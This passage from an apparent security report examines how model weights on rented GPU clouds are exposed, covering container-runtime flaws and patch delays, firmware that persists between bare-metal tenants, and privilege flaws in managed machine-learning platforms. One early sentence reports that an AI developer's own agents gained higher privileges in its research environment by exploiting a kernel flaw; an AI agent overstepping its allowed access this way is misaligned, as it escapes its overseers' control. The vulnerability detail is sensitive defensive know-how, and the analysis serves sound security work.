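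NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266 in July 2025. It also scored 9.0 but had a different cause, a weakness in the small programs the toolkit runs as a container starts. Wiz, whose researchers found it, said a malicious container could gain full administrator access to the host. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, first released on July 15, which lists 1.17.8 as the fixed version. NVIDIA also described a setting that turns off the affected feature, for operators who couldn't update immediately.

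Sample output in Alibaba Cloud's *Vulnerability CVE-2025-23266* (2025) shows that NVIDIA built version 1.17.8 on May 30, more than six weeks before the bulletin. A provider that routinely installed new releases could have had the fix before the flaw became public.

An attacker can use any of these flaws only if they can already run a container or code inside one. The flaws matter less for a developer that rents whole servers, because other tenants' containers run on other servers. AWS says it doesn't consider containers a security boundary and doesn't use them to keep customers apart. An attacker could still run code in the developer's containers through a researcher's stolen account or a malicious package in the developer's software.

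An AI developer's own agents can also be a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained higher privileges in its research environment partly by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw, according to Nanos and colleagues. OpenAI didn't name the flaw but described it as public and recent, so a fix may already have existed.

### How long a cluster stays exposed

A fix protects the whole cluster only once it is running on the last server. The time before that has three parts:

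- The image delay runs from the publication of a fix to the release of a node image that contains it.
- The rollout delay runs from the release of that image to the start of its installation on the cluster.
- The restart delay runs from the start of installation until the last server has restarted with the new image.

The provider controls the image delay unless the customer builds its own image. The delay can vary even between services from the same provider. In November 2025, developers disclosed three flaws in runc, a widely used program that starts containers. AWS published a bulletin, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), and released fixed images for its managed Kubernetes service (EKS) the same day. SageMaker HyperPod customers waited up to 20 days longer.

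Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* first covered the runc flaws on November 10, when Google was still developing fixed versions of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). Google listed those versions on November 27.

| Service | Flaw | Public by | Fixed software available | Image delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKS | runc | November 5, 2025 | November 5 | Less than a day |
| HyperPod | runc | November 5, 2025 | By November 25 | Up to 20 days |
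| GKE | runc | November 5, 2025 | By November 27 | Up to 22 days |
| Alibaba's edge clusters, new servers | NVIDIA toolkit | July 15, 2025 | August 4 | 20 days |

A more heavily managed service therefore doesn't necessarily get fixes sooner. HyperPod's images combine the kernel, GPU driver and networking software, so AWS may have needed more time to test them together. AWS had also moved the dates for some SageMaker components by the time it updated the bulletin on November 18.

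The providers' lists of responsibilities often leave out the container runtime, and the bulletins also help fill that gap. AWS and Google both put the runc fix into their node images but left many customers to install it.

The next table shows who controls each delay when the provider supplies the image.

| Service | Image delay | Rollout delay | Restart delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes | CoreWeave | Customer, until the version reaches end of life | Mostly customer |
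| HyperPod | AWS | Customer, unless automatic patching is on | Customer, whose jobs determine when servers are idle |
| GKE | Google | Google, unless the customer upgrades sooner or postpones | Google or the customer, depending on who starts the upgrade |
| Alibaba Cloud, existing servers | Alibaba Cloud | Customer | Customer |

### CoreWeave

Customers of CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service (CKS) decide when most GPU driver updates reach their servers, but they can choose only the major version, such as 580, according to CoreWeave's *About GPU driver management in CKS*. CoreWeave picks the minor version.

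By default, CoreWeave leaves a new minor version of a GPU driver pending. Customers can choose to have these updates prepared automatically, but servers already in use keep the old driver until they go through a "reconfigure reboot", according to CoreWeave's *Select GPU driver versions in CKS Node Pools*. A customer could therefore select a supported driver, see no error and still be running a version with known flaws.

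Preparing an update early can also cause trouble during a training run. New and replacement servers use the new configuration, while existing ones keep the old one until they restart. If a server failed mid-run, its replacement could have a different driver from the others. CoreWeave warns against mixing driver versions within one job because the resulting problems are hard to diagnose. A cautious team would probably leave the update pending until the run ended.

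The customer loses this choice when a version reaches end of life. On July 29, 2026, CoreWeave deprecated the 535 driver and version 22.04 of the Linux operating system Ubuntu because their makers no longer supplied security fixes. CoreWeave said it would handle the migrations itself.

A version can have serious problems well before then. CoreWeave lists driver 595 as "Supported", with the comment "Not recommended due to bugs and vulnerabilities", yet its instructions for changing drivers use a move from 580 to 595 as the example. Customers should check a version's comment as well as its status before installing it, even if the version appears in the instructions.

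### SageMaker HyperPod

HyperPod customers can update a cluster with the `UpdateClusterSoftware` command. AWS's *Updating the SageMaker HyperPod platform software* recommends ending all workloads first, because the command doesn't move running jobs to other servers. Every server in the cluster has downtime during the update. The command also replaces each server's system disk, so the customer must first copy any data it wants to keep, including checkpoints, to other storage.

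AWS added automatic patching to SageMaker HyperPod in 2026, according to AI Radar's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports AMI versioning and auto-patching* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. The customer has to enable it and choose one of two settings described in AWS's technical documentation. With WhenIdle, HyperPod patches each server once it has no work. With WhenAllIdle, it stops sending new work to any server and waits until the whole cluster is idle before patching.

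Neither WhenIdle nor WhenAllIdle interrupts a running job, so a training run that keeps every server busy for two months could leave them all unpatched for that long. WhenIdle still patches servers that become free during the run, but with WhenAllIdle a single busy server can delay the patch for the rest.

AWS supports a major image version for 12 months and a minor version for six, but supports each patch version only until it releases the next one. Read literally, this support policy makes the customer responsible for an image's vulnerabilities from the day a new patch version comes out, even if the customer's job can't safely stop for another week.

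Customers may have to update often to stay on a supported image. AWS first released the 1.1 series in April 2026, and the latest patch is 1.1.6, so a customer using that series would have had to update about six times to stay supported. AWS can also end support early if it can't fix a security flaw without making larger changes to the image.

AWS is stricter with EKS Auto Mode, in which it manages the servers of a Kubernetes cluster. For the runc flaws, it said that each server would receive the fix within 21 days of its launch, even if the customer had restricted interruptions. A similar limit on HyperPod would restrict how long servers could run without a fix, but it could stop a training job at an inconvenient time.

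### GKE and Alibaba Cloud

On GKE, Google creates patched versions and upgrades servers automatically unless the customer postpones the upgrades. In its bulletins, Google also tells customers to upgrade their own groups of servers. Google delivers updates through release channels, some of which get new versions earlier than others. A customer that doesn't want to wait for a patched version to become the default in its channel can take it from a channel that gets new versions earlier.

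The image delay still applies when servers are managed automatically. A June 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* covered several flaws in containerd, GKE's container runtime, including one that let an attacker read any file on the host. The flaws affected all GKE configurations that use either of the two main node image types, including Autopilot, where Google manages the servers.

Alibaba Cloud left more of the work to customers after NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266. For existing GPU servers in its managed Kubernetes service, customers had to move work off each server, run a repair script and put the server back into use. Alibaba Cloud advised them to do this in batches during off-peak hours, because the repair restarted any programs still running on the server. That advice is less useful for a training job whose servers all depend on each other than for websites that can run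 on other machines.

For new servers, Alibaba Cloud told customers to add a label that selects version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. The label also prevents later versions from installing automatically. A customer that added the label and forgot about it would be protected from this flaw but could miss fixes for later ones.

In Alibaba Cloud's edge clusters, which can include servers outside its own data centres, new servers have installed the fixed toolkit automatically since August 4, 2025. Servers created earlier still needed a manual repair in March 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Fix vulnerability CVE-2025-23266*. The customer would therefore need to know when it created each server, or check the installed version on all of them.

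### Why training teams pin versions

Training teams often pin software, meaning they choose a version and keep it fixed. CoreWeave gives compatibility, performance and reproducibility as reasons. If a team updates a driver during a run and the model then starts learning less well, engineers have to investigate the driver as well as their own code.

A container built with a newer version of CUDA may fail on an older driver. Other problems appear only at scale or after several days. CoreWeave reports that some driver versions slow training more the longer a server stays on, and that some large jobs crash while saving checkpoints.

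CoreWeave recommends testing a new driver on a small, separate group of servers, then installing it in small batches. At each stage, the customer runs a short training job and compares its speed with earlier results. The main cluster stays exposed during these tests, but they are less disruptive than discovering a problem on thousands of GPUs.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake when a serious flaw appears during a run on 10,000 GPUs. All of these figures are assumptions for illustration:

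- Each GPU costs $3 per hour, and the customer keeps paying while it is idle.
- Stopping to install the update takes four hours, including saving a checkpoint, restarting and testing.
- The next planned restart is 21 days away, and adding the update to it would take one extra hour.

The cluster costs $30,000 per hour, so stopping immediately would cost $120,000 and waiting would cost $30,000. Waiting would save the developer $90,000 but add 21 days of exposure. The saving is only 0.6% of the roughly $15.1 million rent for those 21 days.

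Suppose stealing the weights would cost the developer $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. Stopping immediately would be worthwhile if waiting raised the chance of theft by more than about one in 870. The real loss could be much larger, or much smaller because the developer would still have its own copy and a partly trained model may be worth less. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely, but I would not treat one in 870 as a remote risk for a flaw that gives full control of a server.

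The new driver may be a bigger financial risk than the stop to install it. If the driver slowed training by 1% for the remaining 60 days of a run, the lost computing time would cost $432,000, more than three times as much as the stop. This helps explain why a team might refuse even a short interruption, and why it should test the driver elsewhere first.

A workaround can reduce the risk until a patch is installed. For CVE-2025-23266, an operator could turn off the affected feature, and Alibaba Cloud advised customers to run only trusted container images until they had installed the fix. But customers can't always change the setting themselves. CoreWeave manages the NVIDIA software on its Kubernetes clusters and tells customers not to install their own copy, so they would probably have to ask CoreWeave to turn the feature off.

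Some shared computing systems set firm deadlines for patching. EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), published two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, gave sites in the EGI research computing federation one week to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the toolkit. Sites that failed to act risked suspension. Research sites may find such a deadline easier to meet than a frontier developer does if they run many short jobs. But because sites can apply a workaround, the deadline need not force a long job to stop.

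### Old software on rented clusters

In the same tests of 32 clusters that revealed weak separation between tenants, Nanos and colleagues found that many providers were slow to install fixes. CVE-2025-23266 could still be exploited at several providers in 2026, at least eight months after NVIDIA published the fix. The testers used it to escape from a container and gain administrator rights on the host machine.

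That machine was virtual, so the testers had not reached the physical server or other customers' virtual machines. Nanos and colleagues present this as a good example of layered security. But they didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the result shows that an attacker would have faced another barrier but doesn't show whether it would have held. The barrier also wouldn't have protected a checkpoint the customer had stored inside the same virtual machine.

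Bare metal lacks the extra barrier, so an intruder who escapes a container reaches the physical server directly. If one developer has the whole server, the intruder can't reach another tenant this way, but can reach all of the developer's data on it.

Large providers had outdated software too. Microsoft Azure's NVIDIA driver was below the minimum safe version in both environments the testers examined, although its Kubernetes service passed the checks for runc and the NVIDIA toolkit. An unnamed, lower-rated provider failed all four checks in one comparison, with old versions of CUDA, runc, Docker (a program for running containers) and network card firmware.

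The provider whose tenants shared a Kubernetes control plane ran software more than two years out of date, including the NVIDIA program that manages drivers and the toolkit. Software that old would predate the September 2024 fix for CVE-2024-0132, so the cluster may have lacked the fixes for all three toolkit flaws.

Only a few of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others installed patches on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Nanos and colleagues consider this too slow because AI models can help attackers turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. They call the task "trivial" with freely available models, but in their own work some of those models often refused to help, another sometimes produced attacks that didn't work, and people wrote much of the code. On the badly outdated cluster, though, the testers built a working demonstration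 in an afternoon.

The number of published flaws is less alarming. Nanos and colleagues found no clear increase across a group of essential programs that included the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, Kubernetes and Docker. They did find a surge in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, but thought heavier use and more frequent code changes were more likely causes than AI models finding more bugs.

Providers have been advised to join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which gives members details of flaws before publication so they can prepare fixes. This could nearly eliminate the wait for a fixed image. It may help less with flaws that AI models find, because several people using the same model can discover the same flaw at about the same time. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has called private lists for such bugs "a waste of time for everybody". Early notice also does not shorten the delays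 in rolling out the fixed image and restarting jobs on it. A customer with a two-month training run could receive the image on the first day and still be running the old one when the run ends.

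## Firmware that survives from one tenant to the next

A new node image replaces an outdated driver or container runtime, but not the firmware that the server's components store on their own chips. A bare-metal tenant has full administrator rights during the rental and may be able to alter some of that firmware. When the rental ends, the provider rents the same server to someone else.

### What a reinstall leaves in place

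In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) points out that reinstalling the operating system overwrites only the server's disk. The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate chip, so replacing the disk doesn't change them either. The BMC also runs whenever the server has power, even if the server is switched off.

Several other components can keep altered software through a reinstall:

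- The main firmware, called the BIOS or UEFI, starts the processors and loads the operating system.
- The DPU's operating system is on the card, not on the server's disk.
- GPUs, network cards and disks all run firmware. Erasing the data on a disk doesn't replace the firmware that operates it.

The BMC is the most useful of these to an attacker. According to Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, a BMC has continual access to the server's files and memory and can send data to an outside network. Altered BMC firmware might therefore read model weights as they pass through host memory.

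Stealing a whole model this way would be difficult, because BMCs are slow and each server often holds only a slice of the weights. An attacker would probably do better to use the BMC to steal a login or plant a program on the server. Either could give the attacker access to the shared storage, which holds every slice.

### From one tenant's release to the next tenant's first boot

Providers' procedures differ, but a recycled server goes through roughly these steps.

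| Step | What happens | Where altered firmware could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The tenant gives up the server and the provider removes the tenant's accounts | Any component |
| Disk erasure | The provider makes the old data unreadable | Any component, including the disks' own firmware |
| Firmware cleaning | The provider reinstalls firmware, if it does this at all | Any component that the provider skips, or whose firmware fakes the update |
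| Waiting | The server sits in the provider's pool, usually with the BMC running | The same components |
| Installation | The provider or the new tenant installs a node image | The same components |
| First boot | The main firmware starts the processors and then the new operating system | The same components, now running beneath or beside the new tenant's software |

A provider's attempt to clean firmware can fail. If it updates only the components that report an old version, it will miss altered firmware that reports the current one. Some altered firmware can also interfere with its own replacement. Moore cites iLOBleed, malicious software found in 2021 in the BMCs of HPE servers, which faked upgrades and remained in place.

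Altered firmware could affect the new tenant's software during the last two steps. On CoreWeave's Kubernetes servers, the DPU handles the first stage of booting over the network, so a DPU with altered firmware might be able to interfere with what the server loads. According to Moore, some Dell BMCs supply code that the main processor runs before any operating system starts. This is a normal product feature, but anyone who controlled the BMC could misuse it.

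When a machine fails during a training run, the spare that replaces it may have served another tenant shortly before. The provider then has to clean the spare thoroughly while an expensive job waits.

### Cloudborne

Eclypsium showed in 2019 that altered firmware could survive this process on SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud service. It called the problem Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a server and confirmed that its BMC had the latest firmware from Supermicro, the manufacturer. They changed one bit in that firmware, inside a comment in a text file, so the BMC worked as before. They also added a BMC user with administrator rights. Then they returned the server to IBM and rented more machines under another account until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number.

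IBM had removed the extra user, but the altered firmware remained, as did the BMC's logs and main administrator password. A new tenant could learn from the logs what the previous one had done, and the password could help a former tenant regain control.

The experiment showed that altered firmware could persist, but the researchers did not try to spy on another customer. They also made the test easier by choosing a data centre with few servers of that type, so that they could get the same machine again. A real attacker would need the target to receive the altered server, and the provider decides who rents it next. This is less of an obstacle when the target is an AI developer that rents thousands of servers at one site, because many of them may be recycled.

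Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018. IBM published its response the following February, one day before Eclypsium released the research. According to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware of any lurking* (2019), IBM said it would overwrite the firmware of every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that it was up to date. It would also erase the logs and generate new passwords. IBM had found no sign that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

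IBM called the vulnerability low-severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. An IBM spokesperson told Data Center Knowledge that the likely effect on clients was low because the attack was difficult and IBM had taken steps to prevent it. IBM (2019) also argued that BMCs have little processing power and memory, and that each client's BMCs were on a private network.

The private network is a good defence against attacks from other tenants' machines, but it does much less against an altered BMC already inside the new tenant's server. Eclypsium had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it was right that a BMC, though slow, can do great harm because it controls a faster computer. IBM's remedy was sensible, though its bulletin mentions only the BMC and not the main firmware, disks or network cards.

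### BMC flaws since Cloudborne

Cloudborne required the attacker to rent the server first. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker who could reach a BMC over the network take full administrator control without renting the server or having a password. The flaw was in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that many server manufacturers use.

On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, citing "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Moore notes that the US government had warned about weaknesses in remote server management 12 years earlier.

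Eclypsium argues that AI data centres are attractive targets because an attacker could install altered firmware or force thousands of servers to restart endlessly. These are a vendor's predictions, and the listing doesn't show that anyone attacked a GPU cloud. But the danger is plausible for providers that leave the BMC network open to tenants, and Nanos and colleagues found that some had done so. A tenant on such a network could use a flaw like this one to alter the BMC in a server that another customer is still renting.

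To block altered firmware, a BMC is supposed to install new firmware only if it has the manufacturer's digital signature. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw in this check that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that Binarly, a firmware security company, had found a way around the patch. Binarly also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

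The second flaw also defeated a protection that Supermicro calls a root of trust, which was supposed to verify the BMC's software. On the motherboard Binarly tested, the BMC checked only its bootloader (the first program it runs) at startup, so it still ran the software after the researchers altered a later part of it.

Binarly then bypassed the next set of patches too. Supermicro released another set in January 2026, and Ivanov (2026) concluded in *Have you patched?* that these fixed the problem. He noted, however, that Supermicro had not replaced its firmware signing keys, and that on one motherboard the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

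Binarly demonstrated working attacks, but they required administrator access to the BMC. The researchers tested only two motherboard models in detail, although a wide range of Supermicro products use one of the two methods of checking firmware. In January 2026, CISA listed no known exploitation of one of the later flaws, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

Some providers keep that access from tenants. Lambda, for example, operates the BMC itself on its Bare Metal Instances, whereas IBM's customers could use their servers' BMCs in 2019. Withholding the password may not keep tenants out, because some BMCs accept commands without a password from the server's own operating system, which a bare-metal tenant controls.

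The history of these patches also affects how a provider should clean its servers. A provider that promptly installed the second set would still have had a faulty signature check until January 2026. If a tenant had altered a BMC before then, installing the third set through that BMC might not have removed the change.

### DPUs that trust the tenant

A DPU can keep tenants apart only if they can't change its software. But in the default mode for NVIDIA's BlueField DPU models, whoever administers the server can update the DPU's firmware and change some of its settings, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, which labels this mode "host-trusted".

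Trusting the administrator makes sense for a company that owns its servers and employs their administrators. In a bare-metal cloud, however, the tenant is the administrator. Nanos and colleagues write that NVIDIA therefore trusts the same party that the provider is trying to isolate.

NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode, in which the provider can turn off the server's private link to the DPU, stop the server from replacing the card's firmware and block several other functions. The provider controls the mode through the DPU's own operating system or BMC, and the tenant can't switch it on or off from the server.

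Nanos and colleagues looked for the private link in tenants' environments and found it open on at least one misconfigured server. They had checked only a handful of providers at that stage, compared with 25 in their wider security tests. The result shows that a provider can make this mistake, but the sample is too small to show how common the mistake is.

With the link open, a tenant might be able to reach the software that enforces the firewall and separates tenants' networks. Nanos and colleagues also warn that changes to the DPU would survive when the provider reinstalls the server, because the DPU stores its software on the card. They infer this from the design and don't describe testing it. The argument is still convincing, because NVIDIA's documented procedure lets the server install a complete new operating system on a DPU in its default mode.

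In a post for security chiefs, CoreWeave says that the boundary its DPUs enforce is a property of the hardware and that "a misconfiguration cannot weaken it". NVIDIA's documentation suggests otherwise, because a setting determines whether the tenant can reach the DPU. CoreWeave may well use the safer mode, but it doesn't specify the mode on its security architecture page. Nanos and colleagues don't name the provider with the open link, and nothing indicates that it is CoreWeave.

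NVIDIA's latest hardware extends the protection to the network cards that carry traffic between GPUs. A design called BlueField Astra connects the DPU directly to these cards, and NVIDIA says that a bare-metal tenant cannot tamper with the provider's network configuration. Astra requires a BlueField-4 DPU and ConnectX-9 cards, so it won't help customers on older clusters.

### Who can clean a server, and who can check

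The provider has to apply most of the defences, because it has the server between rentals and controls the management network.

| Defence | Who can apply it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling firmware between tenants | Provider | The provider skips a component, or altered firmware fakes the update |
| Hardware root of trust | Provider and hardware maker | It doesn't cover every component |
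| Signed firmware | Hardware maker | The signature check has a flaw, or accepts an old version with known flaws |
| Measured firmware | Provider, and the customer if it receives the measurements | Nobody measures some components, or nobody compares the results |
| Zero-trust mode on the DPU | Provider | The DPU's own software has a flaw |
| A test rental | Customer | It covers one server on one occasion |

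A component that requires signed firmware should refuse to install anything the manufacturer hasn't approved. Measurement records a digital fingerprint of the firmware that started, so that someone can compare it with the expected one, but it doesn't block anything. A provider that measures every server could catch altered firmware that got past the signature check, unless that firmware could also falsify the measurement.

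A root of trust is a component that the rest of the system relies on for these checks. The term covers quite different designs. Supermicro's was supposed to verify the BMC's software. Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes separate hardware whose only task is to wipe and reinstall a server's firmware. This hardware doesn't depend on the old firmware to carry out the update, so it should be much harder for altered firmware to fake an update.

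Oracle says it does this for every type of server it rents, when the server is new and each time it changes tenants. Elsewhere, Oracle says the process reinstalls all of the server's firmware and removes, for example, malicious software in the main firmware and the disks. That is considerably broader than IBM's 2019 promise about BMCs.

NVIDIA publishes software called Infra Controller that other providers can use for the same purpose. NVIDIA says it updates the firmware of the BMC, the main processor and the DPU, blocks tenants from the management interfaces, and cleans servers between tenants. The first principle in its documentation is "The machine is untrustworthy", which is almost the opposite of the assumption behind the default mode of NVIDIA's DPUs. Providers still have to choose to install the software and use it properly.

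The GPU clouds publish less about cleaning firmware between tenants. Lambda promises its latest validated firmware at handover, which is not the same as promising to overwrite firmware that already appears up to date. CoreWeave's security architecture page describes what the DPU does but not whether CoreWeave reinstalls firmware between tenants. Its post for security chiefs suggests seven questions to ask any AI cloud, but none is about firmware reinstallation between tenants.

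NVIDIA lists cleaning among the reasons that bare metal is the most expensive way to isolate tenants. The lost rent is small, since an hour of cleaning would cost the provider $24 for an eight-GPU server rented at $3 per GPU per hour. The larger cost is probably the engineering needed to update many kinds of components automatically and repair the ones that fail during an update.

A customer could repeat Eclypsium's test by making a harmless change to a server, returning it and trying to rent it again. The customer would need the provider's permission and some luck to get the same machine back. The Register also suggested that customers overwrite the firmware themselves where possible. On many clouds they can't, because the provider blocks tenants from the BMC to protect the next tenant, which also stops the current tenant from inspecting or cleaning it.

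The customer therefore needs evidence of what the provider has done. Attestation reports can help, but as with confidential computing, they cover only the components someone chose to measure. The customer should ask for a list of the components whose firmware the provider reinstalls, confirmation that it reinstalls the firmware regardless of the version reported, the mode of each DPU, and firmware measurements for each server at handover. It should ask for the same evidence for spare servers added during a run.

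### Attacks seen so far

Attackers have exploited BMC flaws and installed persistent malware on BMCs. iLOBleed could erase a server's disks on command and had been in place since about 2020, according to Moore. However, neither iLOBleed nor the attacks behind CISA's listing are known to have involved altered firmware passing from one cloud tenant to another. On a GPU cloud, the public evidence consists of a misconfigured DPU and exposed BMC networks, which would make such an attack easier but don't show that one has happened.

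The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because security software on the server can't easily inspect a BMC or DPU, and a provider that never compares firmware with a clean copy wouldn't find a change. But an attacker who wanted a particular developer's weights would usually find it simpler to steal an employee's password than to alter a server, get the change past the provider's cleaning and hope that the developer rented that machine next.

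## Flaws in managed machine-learning platforms that expose models

On a managed machine-learning platform such as Google's Vertex AI, an attacker who steals a junior employee's password can sometimes access every model the company keeps there, because the platform works through accounts with much broader permissions than the employee has.

When a customer submits a training job, the platform fetches the data, starts the machines and saves the finished model. It does this under a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The provider often creates this account and sets its permissions. Google calls such accounts service agents, AWS uses default service roles, and Microsoft uses managed identities.

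Any code on the machine running a training job can obtain temporary credentials for the service account, including the training code the user wrote. A user who is allowed to submit jobs but not to read another team's files can therefore submit a job that reads them. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

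The table lists the main public findings. A "project" is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources and permissions.

| Platform | Starting point | Access gained | Provider's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training (2024) | Permission to create a training job | All storage in the project | Fixed |
| Vertex AI deployment (2024) | A malicious model the customer deploys | Every deployed model in the project | Fixed |
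| Hugging Face (2024) | An uploaded model | Potentially other customers' private models | Fixed |
| Replicate (2024) | An uploaded model | Other customers' prompts and results | Fixed |
| SAP AI Core (2024) | Permission to run a training job | Other customers' models, data and cloud credentials | Fixed |
| Azure Machine Learning (2025) | Write access to the platform's storage | The job's rights, up to control of the whole subscription | Intended, but partly changed |
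| AWS SageMaker (2025) | A notebook, or a malicious model | All object storage in the account | "Operating as expected", but default narrowed |
| Ray on Vertex AI (2026) | A read-only role | The project's storage | "Working as intended" |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine (2026) | Permission to update an agent | The project's storage and saved chats | "Working as intended", with new guidance later |
| Vertex AI upload software (2026) | The victim's project ID | The model being uploaded | Fixed |

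Security companies found all of these flaws, and they sell products that look for such problems. They mostly tested their own accounts, and none reported a real theft.

### Two flaws inside a customer's project

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in Vertex AI. Exploiting the first required only permission to create a custom training job. The job ran under a service agent that could read, change and delete files in all of the project's storage, so someone with access to one small experiment could have copied another team's checkpoints.

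The other flaw exposed a customer's models if an employee downloaded a malicious model from a public site and deployed it. The malicious model's code gained read-only access to the area where Google ran the customer's models, which was enough to copy all of them. Unit 42 also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's console did not let even customers export these tuned models.

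An adapter is useful only with the base model it was made for, and Unit 42 doesn't report obtaining a base model. Losing an adapter would therefore be less serious than losing a complete frontier model, though it could still reveal what a company had taught its model. Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media also reported.

### Flaws that crossed between customers

A customer can limit the damage from flaws like these by keeping its most valuable weights in a separate project. That precaution doesn't help if one customer can break into another's part of the platform. In early 2024, Wiz found three platforms where this was possible or nearly possible.

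The most serious case was SAP AI Core, a service from the business-software company SAP. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers used an ordinary customer account and a training job to gain administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster that customers shared. With those rights, an attacker could have read other customers' models, data and code. The cluster also held the credentials SAP's service used to fetch customers' data from AWS, Azure and elsewhere, so an attacker could also have reached data in clouds that SAP doesn't run.

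Several services inside SAP's network required no password because SAP trusted the network. SAP fixed the first flaw 22 days after Wiz reported it. Wiz bypassed that fix within two weeks, and SAP did not finish fixing all the flaws until May 15, nearly four months after the first report. Customers could not have sped up the repairs because they controlled none of the faulty components.

Hugging Face runs a large site for sharing AI models and also runs the models for its users. Wiz uploaded a malicious model and broke out of the space reserved for it. It obtained secrets from the shared cluster and showed that it could use them to move further into the cluster. It also found that it could overwrite other customers' container images in a shared store. Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models, which goes somewhat further than what it demonstrated.

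Hugging Face wrote that it had resolved all the issues. It still accepts models in the pickle format because many developers use it, even though loading a pickle file can run code. It scans these files, labels the dangerous ones and promotes a safer format, Safetensors. It also calls moving away from pickle a "shared responsibility". That is fair when a developer ignores a warning and loads a dangerous file on a laptop, but it doesn't describe the break-out well, because only Hugging Face could keep customers from reaching each other's models.

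Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, put requests from several customers in a shared queue. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how an uploaded model could intercept those requests. Wiz tested this against its own account, where it read a request and changed the answer. An attacker could also have sent questions to private models, but Wiz doesn't describe a way to copy their weights.

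According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the company knew it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought its network separation gave it time. It had overlooked that the customer's container and Replicate's own trusted program shared a network. Replicate blocked the attack within a day of speaking to Wiz, about two weeks after the first report, and found no sign that anyone else had used it. Ben Sasson (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, described reaching Replicate's shared queue again, this time by escaping from a container.

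In June 2026, Unit 42 disclosed a flaw that attackers could exploit without an account on the victim's project. When a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI without choosing a storage location, Google's software picked one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An outsider who owned a location with that name could receive the model. Attackers needed to know the victim's project ID, which is often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0 of the software, but customers install updates themselves, so those who haven't updated may still be exposed.

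### Behaviour that providers called intended

For the remaining findings, the provider maintained that the platform had worked correctly. These findings matter more for the division of responsibility, because a customer who waits for a fix may never get one.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, examined Ray on Vertex AI, Google's service for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with the platform's supposedly read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine, and from there read and write the project's storage. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended", but asked its product team to consider whether a fix was needed.

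The service agent behind this access has the same name as the one Unit 42 used in its training-job attack 14 months earlier. Google had fixed the problem, but evidently did not remove the agent's broad access to storage.

Shparaga and Hasson also looked at Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Anyone allowed to update an agent could gain the permissions of its service agent, which could read saved conversations and the project's stored files. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported nearly the same problem in March 2026. Agent Engine doesn't train models, but it would have exposed any checkpoints a company kept in the same project.

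After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the rights the deployed agent needs. Following this advice removes most of the exposure, but customers who had deployed agents before the revision had little reason to look for new documentation about an account they never created.

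Microsoft's position on Azure Machine Learning is easier to defend. Orca Security found in 2025 that a user who could write to the platform's storage could replace the scripts that jobs run, and the new scripts would run with the rights of the job's machine. Microsoft answered that it treats access to this storage as equivalent to access to the machine. That is reasonable up to a point, since anyone who can rewrite a program can control what it does.

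Orca objected that the access spread beyond the platform, and gave two examples. In the first, it read a secret from a separate store, but only after giving the job's identity administrator rights over that store, and the customer, not Microsoft, makes that choice. The second example is stronger because it relied on a default setting, which let jobs act as the person who had created the machine. In Orca's test that person controlled the whole subscription (Azure's unit of billing and administration), so the low-level user gained the same control. An administrator who granted someone access to a storage folder could hardly have expected this.

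Microsoft called the behaviour intended but changed it anyway. Jobs now run from a saved copy of the code, so altering the stored script no longer affects existing jobs. Microsoft also promised to turn the default setting off in a future version.

Microsoft and Google have treated read-only roles differently. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a separate flaw that let a user with the "Reader" role run code in other people's notebooks, and Microsoft fixed it. A user with Google's "Viewer" role could do something very similar, but Google called that behavior intended. The two cases may differ in ways the companies haven't explained, but a customer can't assume that "read-only" means the same thing on both clouds.

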